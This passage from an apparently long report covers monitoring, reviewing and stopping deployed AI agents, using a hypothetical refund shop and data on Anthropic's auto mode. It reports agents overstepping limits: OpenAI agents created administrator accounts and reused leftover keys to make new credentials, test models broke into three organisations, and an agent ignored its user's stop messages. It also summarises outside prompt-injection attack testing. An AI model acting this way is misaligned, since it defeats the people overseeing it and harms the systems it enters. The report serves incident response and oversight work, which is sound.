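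A shop that issues refunds can't undo a payment by restoring the earlier state. Before sending any money, it can have the payment service calculate a preview that shows the order, the card that would receive the money, and what the customer's total refunds would be afterward. It can then give the reviewer this preview instead of the tool call alone.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use from May to June 2026, using sessions flagged by its safety system from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

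Users in this comparison chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. One user, an engineer at the software company Gusto, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that he leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain the riskiest work and will show more serious harm even if both kinds of review are equally good. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

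Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the same number of sessions contained serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how often the grading model was wrong. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't show how much.

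### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it let through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

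Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the unseen set is the better guide. If the miss rate there also began at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, with 6% from attacks that were still missed and almost 2% from attacks that had previously been caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks that Apollo shared. The 7% can't replace the 17% from March, because these attacks were deliberately malicious, while the March test covered agents that were trying to help.

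Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 4% on the success rate. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside researcher reported a successful attack in late August.

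### Where auto mode runs now

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscribers. The figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code. An agent that handles mail or calendars can do different kinds of damage, and few of its mistakes are as easy to undo as an edit to a code project.

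Claude Code has since made auto mode the default for business customers too. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against the software on November 12, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions started by a script, and those under the settings for US health data, begin with manual approval. In a scripted session, the software refuses any call that needs approval unless the deployer has provided a way to grant it. A company that builds an agent on this software therefore has to turn auto mode on itself.

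The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the March results whether the current version misses more or less.

### Errors that agent and reviewer share

A second model offers less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Choosing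 a second model from a different company may therefore help less than a deployer expects.

Adding more reviewers has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

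*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges never raises this number above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about five. Using a different kind of model as the reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such decisions and found that both kinds made errors in the same places.

Suppose that 20 of the refund shop's 50 daily errors come from a clause in the refund policy that the agent and the reviewer misread in the same way. The reviewer approves all 20. If it also misses 17% of the other 30, it lets through about 25 errors a day, half of the total. A test using errors that the shop had invented without this clause in mind would have shown a miss rate of 17%.

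Giving the reviewing model better evidence may reduce shared errors more than adding another model would. Wu and colleagues gave one reviewing model only the text of each command, and harm occurred in 44% of the tasks with a destructive tool. When the same model also saw what the command had done, harm fell to 1%. A report of a command's effects can't correct a misread refund policy, though, so finding that kind of error still requires the random sample.

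### Which work a second model can approve

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The users Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic also keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts show how satisfied users divide the work but don't establish whether doing so prevents harm.

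Routine refunds are good candidates for delegation because there are many of them and each mistake costs little. Suppose a model's review costs two cents per request, or $200 a day for all 10,000. If the model catches half of the 50 errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the valid requests, staff have to review 65 blocked requests, which costs another $81. If they recognise half of the 25 real errors, the shop spends about $280 a day to avoid about $750 in wrong payments. Mailings to hundreds of customers and changes to the refund policy should still require a person's approval.

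A second model could also change which large refunds need a person. On the original figures, a human review saves more than it costs for refunds above $500. If the model stopped 83% of errors first, only 0.085% of the refunds it passed would be wrong, and the threshold would rise to about $2,900. If it stopped only half, because both models made some of the same mistakes, the threshold would be $1,000. In that case, a shop that had assumed 83% without measuring it would stop reviewing refunds between $1,000 and $2,900 that still needed a person.

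## Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Suppose the refund shop installs an update at nine in the morning and the agent's error rate jumps from 0.5% to 20%. The reviewing model makes the same mistake, so it lets the payments through. The shop will respond faster if it has already agreed on what to do. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agent systems, advises deployers to plan recovery when they deploy an agent instead of improvising after an incident. The refund shop's plan could have eight steps:

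1. Confirm the alert against a record the agent didn't write, such as the payment ledger.
2. Set the severity.
3. Stop the agent or restrict what it can do.
4. Preserve the traces before anyone changes or deletes them.
5. Find every case the fault could have affected.
6. Reverse the wrong actions, or compensate for those the shop can't reverse.
7. Tell the people affected.
8. Add the failure to the tests, and restart the agent only when it passes.

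### What each delay costs

The agent decides about 417 requests an hour. At a 20% error rate, it makes about 83 wrong refunds an hour, worth $5,000. If the shop takes six hours to detect the fault, two to decide what to do and one to stop the agent, the agent makes 750 wrong refunds in those nine hours, worth $45,000.

| Delay | Now | Halved | Wrong refunds avoided | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
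| Detecting | 6 hours | 3 hours | 250 | $15,000 |
| Deciding | 2 hours | 1 hour | 83 | $5,000 |
| Stopping | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 42 | $2,500 |
| All three | 9 hours | 4.5 hours | 375 | $22,500 |

Faster detection would save the most because detection takes the longest. One reviewer can check 20 random cases in an hour and should find about four errors. At the baseline error rate, only about one in 7,500 samples of 20 cases would contain three or more errors. Checking 20 cases right after every update costs $25 and could cut detection from six hours to about one, which would save $25,000 here.

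The time of day also matters. At nine in the morning, the shop has nine hours before the day's bank transfers leave at six in the evening. If it holds that batch at the first serious alert, it can still cancel the wrong payments, but customers with valid refunds will also wait longer.

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, reacted much faster to a human error on February 6, 2026. It meant to pay small cash prizes, but an input error sent 695 customers a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion. According to Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, the exchange made the payments at 7:00 p.m., recognised the mistake at 7:20, began blocking trading and withdrawals at 7:35 and had blocked them all by 7:40. The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users* reports that Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins.

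### How fast organisations say they can stop

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% said within 60 minutes and 7% said longer. Among 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour.

In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, and 39% did not know whether such a process existed. These answers don't show how many organisations lack one, because an auditor may never have seen a procedure that the operations team knows well. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, which gives it an interest in finding a gap.

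In another survey, which asked specifically about agents, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to incidents took five hours or longer (Cloud Security Alliance, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, 2026). The respondents were 445 IT and security professionals, surveyed in September and November 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Kiteworks, also a vendor, reports in *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* that 21% of the 459 organisations in its survey can automatically terminate a misbehaving agent's access.

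The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates its evidence. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, but a bank that is least prepared in kill switches can still have a working one.

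These surveys record what people believe about their organisations. The refund shop can get a better figure by running a drill at a quiet hour and timing how long the agent keeps making refund calls after the stop command.

### Severity levels and the right to stop

The shop rated each kind of failure before launch, but an incident's severity also depends on how many cases it affects. A single undeserved $60 refund is within the normal error rate, but 83 an hour is an emergency.

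| Severity | Example | Time limit after the alert | Who may stop the agent | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent sends one customer's details to another | 5 minutes | Anyone on duty | Withdraw all the agent's credentials |
| High | Three or more wrong refunds in 20 checked cases | 15 minutes | The on-call worker | Block the refund tool and hold the transfer batch |
| Medium | Eight or more errors in a day's 500 checks, or missing traces | 2 hours | The customer-service shift lead or the on-call worker | Send new requests to staff |
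| Low | Repeated calls that waste money but change nothing | Next working day | The engineer in charge of the agent | Lower the limit on calls |

The person named in the table stops or restricts the agent if nobody has shown that the alert is false by the time limit. In the example, a 15-minute limit instead of a two-hour discussion would save $8,750. This rule also covers cases like the one on June 27, when OpenAI's staff confirmed an alert but let the run continue. The shop also needs an automatic stop in case nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

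### When to stop before investigating

Stopping the agent for an hour leaves staff with 417 requests to decide, which would take $521 of their working time. If the alert is real and the error rate is 20%, each further hour the agent runs adds about $4,875 to the usual losses. On average, stopping is therefore cheaper if the chance that the alert is real exceeds $521 ÷ $4,875, or about 11%.

| Suspected error rate | Extra loss per hour if the alert is real | Stop first if the chance that it is real exceeds |
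|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4,875 | 11% |
| 5% | $1,125 | 46% |
| 1% | $125 | Never, on cost alone |

These thresholds assume that the shop can't recover the money. If it can recover half, they double. But $521 is probably too high for a short pause. Deciding 417 requests an hour by hand would take 21 clerks, so most requests would wait, and after a false alarm the agent could work through them quickly. Few customers would mind a refund arriving a few hours late.

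Some work can't easily be paused. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US bank regulator FDIC, told American Banker that taking an AI system offline without a fallback in the middle of payments or fraud screening is itself an incident. He recommends gradual controls, from slowing the system down to stopping it completely.

An on-call worker should stop the agent before investigating when the harm is growing or permanent and the shop can easily lift the stop. If stopping the agent could do serious harm, for example because it also blocks orders on stolen cards, the worker should restrict only the faulty function while investigating. An alert about one refund justifies holding that refund but not stopping the agent. The single-check monitor described earlier produces 244 alerts a day, most of them false, so the agent would hardly ever run if each one stopped it. Managers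 should also accept some unnecessary stops, or the on-call worker will hesitate when a stop is urgent.

### Why closing the session is not enough

Closing a session ends the agent's conversation but may leave its other work running. Refunds it has already queued can still go out, and a second agent it started can keep writing to customers. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that Yue had to shut down OpenClaw on the computer that hosted it because her messages didn't stop it.

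Finding everything that needs to be shut down can take days. Early on July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the internal model family involved was shut down. On July 29, they found and stopped another version of the model.

Credentials can also outlast the agent that obtained them. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the old credential would not have prevented this, because the agents could make another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from removing its identity and all its access rights, and says every connected system must be notified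 of the removal.

A half-finished transaction is harder to handle because the shop may not know whether it went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that when a tool times out, the request may have failed, may have succeeded or may still be in progress. If the payment provider checks authority only when it accepts a request, withdrawing the agent's credentials afterwards won't cancel the payment. A clerk who sees no refund in the ledger and sends one by hand may pay the customer twice.

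Some providers accept a unique reference, called an idempotency key, and ignore a second request with the same key. The clerk can then retry safely, but only until the key expires. Without such a key, the clerk has to wait for a final status from the provider.

Zhu and colleagues tested recovery from such failures in simulations. Two language models certifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks with advice from a planning program and nine without it. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three other methods each completed 28 of 37 tasks. The planner had a list of every possible outcome, which a real shop would not have. The results suggest that a model needs guidance to recover safely, but a written procedure may work as well as a complicated planner.

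### Four ways to restrict the agent

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | New cases | Queued jobs, other agents and calls already under way | A moderate rise in ordinary errors |
| Read-only operation | Payments, messages and changes to records | Access to customer data | Wrong refunds, while the agent can still gather evidence for staff |
| Withdrawing credentials | New calls to systems that check the withdrawal | Requests those systems have already accepted, and copied or newly made credentials | Data leaks, or an agent that gets around its limits |
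| Full shutdown | The agent, its queues and every agent it started | Payments the provider has accepted, and copied credentials | An attack, or a serious fault with an unknown cause |

After the faulty update, the shop could switch the agent to read-only operation and hold the transfer batch. The agent could still look up orders for the clerks, but it could not pay or promise anything. If it had sent customers' details to strangers, the shop would also need to block its access to customer records.

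The shop needs to test each measure with the agent running. If a pause blocks new conversations but leaves the payment queue open, it might look successful on the agent's dashboard while payments still go out.

### Preserving evidence and finding every case

A full shutdown can destroy evidence that exists only in the agent's working memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating the agent and saving a copy of its working environment, along with the logs, conversation history, memory and any documents it retrieved. The shop should also suspend automatic deletion of old traces and record which versions of the model, instructions and refund policy were in use. Someone should note the time of each decision so the shop can later calculate its delays.

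In nine hours the agent decided 3,750 requests. The shop knows that about 750 are wrong, but not which ones, so it has to check them all. Checking them takes about 188 hours and costs $4,700, which is worth it if the shop recovers more than about a tenth of the $45,000. The clerks can start with the kind of request that caused the first confirmed errors. They should also check a sample from before the update, because the fault may predate it.

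The search depends on knowing which actions were the agent's. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell AI agents from humans. At the refund shop, the agent should have its own account in the payment system so that clerks don't have to separate its refunds from their own.

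### What the shop can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the person or program responsible has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A compensating action leaves the first action in place but makes up for it at a known and limited cost.

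| Class | Example at the refund shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | None needed |
| Restorable | Changing an internal note | Put the old note back |
| Compensable | Refusing a refund that the shop owes | Pay it, with an apology |
| Hard to recover | Sending $60 to a customer who was not owed it | Ask for the money back |
| Irreversible | Sending one customer's address to another | None; the shop can only warn the customer and limit further harm |

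The same payment can move from one class to another. While it is in the transfer batch, the shop can cancel it. Once the agent has emailed the customer about it, the shop can still keep the money but has to withdraw a promise. After six o'clock, the shop needs the customer's cooperation or a lengthy process with the bank to get the money back.

Restoring an earlier version can erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, putting back a saved copy erased someone else's later edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. If the refund shop restored its database from the morning's backup, it would lose the day's new orders, and the refunds would still be in customers' accounts.

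*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces compensation to a database technique called sagas, which splits a long transaction into small steps and gives each one an operation that can undo its effects. The paper warns that a model asked to work out the repair may invent the details, so the shop should write the undo operations in advance and never ask the faulty agent to correct its own refunds. If several agents have changed the same order, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026).

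Ready-made tools for rolling back an agent's actions are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed. The shop also has to test any "undo" it relies on. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's own draft reversibility ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 items as harder to reverse than the drafts had.

Bithumb's last 0.3% shows how difficult it can be to recover money once it has left the company. By Bloomingbit's figures, 1,788 bitcoins were still missing, worth about $127 million that day. Financial News (2026) quotes the exchange as saying that it was individually contacting customers who had sold their bitcoins. In April, The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reported that Bithumb had asked a court to freeze seven bitcoins because some recipients refused to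 return them. A shop would rarely go to court over $60. Fifteen minutes of a clerk's time costs $6.25, so one polite request is worthwhile if more than about one customer in ten pays the money back.

### Telling people and restarting

A person should write the messages to customers, since the agent may repeat its mistake in the explanation. Someone who received money by mistake needs to know the amount, the reason and how to return it, preferably before spending it. Someone whose address has leaked needs a warning at once, even if the shop is still counting cases. Weeks reportedly passed before the Australian government learned of the access to Medicare, and a shop should tell people sooner than that. The law also requires some notices and sets deadlines for them.

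The fastest way to restart is usually to restore the previous version of the agent, whose error rate the shop has already measured. This works only if the update caused the fault. If the model's developer changed something at the same time, the old version may fail too, so the shop should first run it on some of the cases that went wrong.

A repaired version has to pass those cases repeatedly, along with a set of ordinary requests to check that the repair hasn't made the agent too strict. If the error rate were still 20%, the agent would get 20 random requests right only about 1% of the time. Twenty correct decisions are therefore good evidence that the rate has fallen below 20%, but they can't show that it is back to 0.5%. The agent should restart with 5% of requests and follow the same release conditions as before.

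The on-call worker may stop the agent without anyone's approval, but the monitoring owner should approve the restart. An unnecessary stop costs the shop a few hundred dollars an hour, while an agent restarted with the fault still in place costs $5,000 an hour. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for company networks, in which only the security team can lift some restrictions on a person's or agent's access.

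## Who is responsible for monitoring, and what it costs

In the refund shop's incident plan, the monitoring owner approves the restart after a stop, which may take a few days a year. During the rest of the year, someone has to pay staff to read samples and alerts, adjust the thresholds when the agent changes, and notice unanswered warnings.

### What happens without an owner

Suppose the shop funds its agent as a six-month project. Five people build and test it, release it in stages and move on to the next product. After they leave, the developer replaces the model, customers learn which stories get a refund, and the payment provider changes the format of its records. A year later, the 0.5% baseline is out of date, and nobody is responsible for measuring a new one.

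An alert can go unanswered if it arrives in a channel that customer service, engineering and finance all read, because each team can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. In 2025 Rao and colleagues gathered the views of more than 250 workshop participants on monitoring AI systems after launch. It remained an open question who should monitor the systems and who should fix the faults that monitoring reveals. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

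An owner also needs the authority to stop an agent that saves the company money. Having staff decide all 10,000 requests would cost the shop $12,500 a day. If the agent's error rate rose to 2%, four times the baseline, it would misdirect $12,000 a day and still look slightly cheaper than staff who made no mistakes. The savings may also appear in customer service's budget while the wrong refunds appear in finance's. The customer-service manager then sees only the savings, and would have to find $12,500 a day to pay staff if the agent stopped. An owner who needs this manager's permission may well be refused.

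There is little direct evidence that having a named owner improves results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it was linked to a way of correcting faults, such as changing a routing rule or replacing the model. In the governance studies it covers, monitoring required ownership and a way to escalate problems. But descriptions of hospitals with such arrangements can't show how much worse those hospitals would have done without them. The case for a named owner rests mostly on the incidents of 2026 and the incentives just described.

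### What the owner decides

A job title won't settle an argument about whether to stop the agent, so the shop should write down who makes each decision.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Widening the release | The owner, under the conditions written before launch |
| Which actions wait for a person | The owner, after consulting finance |
| How many cases to sample, and who reads the alerts | The owner, within the budget |
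| Stopping the agent | The owner, the deputy or the on-call worker, without asking anyone |
| Dismissing an alert as false | The clerk who reviews it, with spot checks by the owner |
| What to tell affected customers | The owner, with legal advice |
| Restarting the agent | The owner, or the deputy in the owner's absence |
| Retiring the agent for good | Senior management, on the owner's advice |

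Teams can easily overlook the question of who has the right to dismiss alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automatic monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. At the refund shop, a second clerk could reread ten dismissed alerts a week, which would take half an hour.

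The agent runs all 168 hours of the week, but an owner who works 40 hours is present for less than a quarter of them. The deputy therefore needs the same powers and access as the owner, and the two should not take holidays at the same time. When neither the owner nor the deputy is working, the on-call worker can stop the agent but has to wait for one of them to restart it.

The owner shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings. The head of finance might be a better choice at the refund shop, because wrong payments appear in that department's accounts. But wrongful refusals don't hurt finance, so the owner should also report refusals and complaints to whoever is responsible for customers.

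When the owner leaves, the successor needs the current baseline, the versions of the agent and model it applies to, the open incidents and the contacts at the payment provider. Alerts should go to a duty address that the shop can reassign, because a personal mailbox may close with its owner's account. The successor should answer a planted alert and stop the agent in a drill, so that a missing password is discovered while the old owner, who knows the system, is still there.

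### Product team, central team or both

The owner can work in the team that built the agent or in a central team that monitors all of the company's agents. A company can also divide the work between the two teams.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the refund policy and can correct the agent quickly | Has a reason to play down faults in its own work, and puts off monitoring when new features are due |
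| Central team | Can compare agents and has no stake in any one of them | Knows each task less well and can become a bottleneck |
| Both | Combines knowledge of the task with an outside check | Each team may assume that the other is handling a problem |

A central team becomes expensive if it reads every alert. If 30 agents each produce 60 alerts, the team has 1,800 to review a day, which takes 90 hours at three minutes each. If its staff don't know the products and need nine minutes per alert, the reviews take 270 hours.

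Large companies will probably do best to divide the work between product teams and a central team, with one person in the product team responsible for each agent. The central team can run the trace storage, plant errors to test each monitor, and keep a list of every agent in use. It should also have the authority to stop any agent. To prevent gaps, the company should assign each type of alert to one recipient and set a time after which unanswered alerts go to the central team. A small company won't have two teams, but someone outside the product team can still check the agent owner's figures once a month.

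### How OpenAI and Anthropic reorganised

OpenAI moved towards central control after the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and the response can require experts from several teams. The company is therefore adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

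OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. The report lists these reforms under "Changes made", but describes much of the new procedure in the future tense. The company promises clearer ownership by teams but does not commit to naming a single person for each incident.

Anthropic reassigned staff before its own incidents came to light. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

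Despite this effort, Anthropic overlooked the tests in which its models broke into three organisations. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where internet access had mistakenly been left open. Anthropic writes that its work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. So even a company that moves 150 engineers can leave a system unmonitored if nobody has recorded that it needs monitoring. The person responsible for monitoring at a deployer should start by finding out which agents are running, including those run by contractors.

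After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability. It built a classifier that blocks apparent attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to check the environment's settings before every test and confirm that each task can be solved. An agent that can't complete its task will often look for other ways, as OpenAI's agents had.

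By spring, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every flagged one. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them. A deployer that adds agents without adding reviewers will probably face a similar backlog.

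### Whether one owner excuses everyone else

Naming an owner could make other people less careful. A clerk who notices an odd refund may say nothing, assuming the owner has already seen it. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring everyone who works with the agent to report faults and the owner to respond. If a clerk hears nothing within a day, the report should go to the deputy and then to the owner's manager.

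A named owner can also become a convenient person to blame. Suppose the owner asks for a daily sample of 500 cases after an update, management pays for only 200, and the shop then discovers a fault late. Management chose to accept slower discovery. If the shop keeps the owner's requests and the replies, it can later show who made that choice.

Some US hospitals use predictive AI to estimate things like a patient's risk of readmission. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey of hospital IT, 74% of hospitals that used such software said more than one group was accountable for evaluating it. The most common were a dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%).

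A committee is a sensible place to discuss a change to the shop's refund policy, because its members can see different consequences. But it is a poor way to stop an agent at two in the morning, so it should review stops afterwards rather than approve them beforehand.

### The refund agent's monitoring budget

Each day the shop's staff read 200 random cases, decide on 100 refunds above $500 and review 60 alerts from the two-check monitor. At three minutes each, this takes 18 hours and costs $450, or 15% of the $3,000 the agent misdirects on an average day.

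That comparison leaves out some of the costs. Computing for the monitor adds $200 a day at two cents a case, and an owner who costs $120,000 a year, including overheads, adds about $330 a day. The comparison also treats all $3,000 as preventable, but monitoring stops only some of the errors.

To estimate how much monitoring saves, suppose the clerks recognise half of the errors put in front of them and the shop can't recover money once it has left. On these assumptions, the gate for large refunds prevents $200 of losses a day, as calculated earlier. The remaining requests account for $2,600 of wrong payments. The monitor flags 80% of these errors, and the clerks recognise half of the flagged ones before the six o'clock transfer:

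$2,600 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $1,040

| Item | Hours a day | Cost a day | Wrong payments prevented a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random cases | 10 | $250 | Almost none directly |
| 100 approvals above $500 | 5 | $125 | $200 |
| 60 alerts | 3 | $75 | $1,040 |
| Computing for the monitor | – | $200 | Included in the alerts |
| Owner | – | $330 | None directly |
| Total | 18 | $980 | $1,240 |

Monitoring therefore saves $260 a day more than it costs, or about $95,000 a year. The advantage is much smaller than a comparison of $450 with $3,000 suggests, and a modest change in the assumptions could turn it into a loss.

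The two most expensive items, the owner and the random sample, prevent almost nothing on an ordinary day, so a manager who wants to cut costs will look at them first. They are valuable mainly on the rare bad days. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate to 5% in a way that the monitor can't detect. The sample would contain about ten errors on the first day instead of one. If the shop had relied on complaints and discovered the fault after eight days, it would have lost another $189,000, enough to pay for the sample for just over two years.

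The owner is most valuable when a fault is serious and every hour is expensive. During the 20% error rate described earlier, cutting a two-hour discussion to 15 minutes saved $8,750, enough to pay for the owner for almost four weeks. Part of this saving comes from the written rules, which a shop could adopt without a full-time owner, though someone would still have to keep them current and make sure staff know them.

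### When monitoring costs more than it saves

Some companies will object that monitoring costs more than it saves, and on ordinary days they may be right.

| Situation | Cost a day | Prevented a day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $980 | $1,240 | +$260 |
| Clerks recognise 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's testers | $980 | $337 | −$643 |
| The error rate is 0.05% | $935 | $124 | −$811 |
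| Refunds leave at once, and a fifth of the money flagged too late comes back | $980 | $408 | −$572 |

At an error rate of 0.05%, the agent makes five wrong decisions a day, worth $300, so even perfect monitoring would cost more than it saved. The shop should therefore monitor less. Under the break-even rule for reviews, the smallest refund worth a person's time rises from $500 to $5,000, which would remove nearly all approvals. The monitoring model would also save less than the $200 a day it costs.

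A smaller plan could include the ledger comparison, a review of 50 random cases a day, and an owner who spends one day a week on the agent, for about $130 a day. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would contain at least one error on 92% of days, compared with about 2.5% of days at the normal rate. The shop could no longer notice small increases, but a doubling of the normal rate would cost only $300 a day.

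The shop can't use a low error rate to justify stopping all sampling, because it knows the rate only from sampling. A team that measured 0.05% a year ago and then stopped sampling has no current rate to use in the calculation.

If refunds go out immediately, the alerts arrive too late to stop them. The cheapest fix is probably to go back to holding all payments until six o'clock, which restores the original saving.

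Other actions are harder to delay or reverse. A travel company's agent, for example, might handle 10,000 booking changes a day with the same 0.5% error rate. Each error cancels the wrong ticket, which the airline won't reinstate, and costs $600. Having a person approve every change would cost $12,500 a day. If the reviewers caught half of the errors, they would prevent $15,000 of losses a day, so full human review would pay for itself, unlike at the refund shop.

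The travel company has a better option if the monitor can run before each cancellation. With the same detection rates as at the refund shop, the monitor could hold the 60 flagged changes for review and let the others proceed. That would prevent about $12,000 of losses for $275 in review and computing. It would miss more errors than a person checking everything, so the company could also require a person's approval for its most expensive tickets.

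None of these calculations includes harms that can't be priced. A company has to prevent those through the design of the agent's tools, whatever its monitoring budget.

### What hospitals and other deployers can afford

Many organisations monitor only some of the AI they use. In the 2024 hospital survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored or evaluated at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. More hospitals checked their models for accuracy (82%) than for bias (74%).

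Those figures describe older kinds of AI, and hospitals have since quickly adopted newer kinds. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of patients' appointments. Richwine and colleagues expect this pace to make it harder to build up the necessary staff and develop effective governance. Hospitals may therefore monitor a smaller share of their current AI than the 2024 figures suggest.

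Shortages of money and trained staff are a recurring obstacle. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospitals, found that most lacked adequate resources for AI governance, including trained people and a willingness to supervise continuously. It lists limited funding, lack of time and staff turnover among the difficulties. In one study it cites, only 44% of hospitals assessed bias, and larger and more profitable hospitals were more likely to do so.

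Most of this software gives a score or a draft to a clinician, who then decides what to do. An agent that acts by itself needs closer monitoring, so the hospital figures are only a rough guide to how well other companies would monitor their agents.

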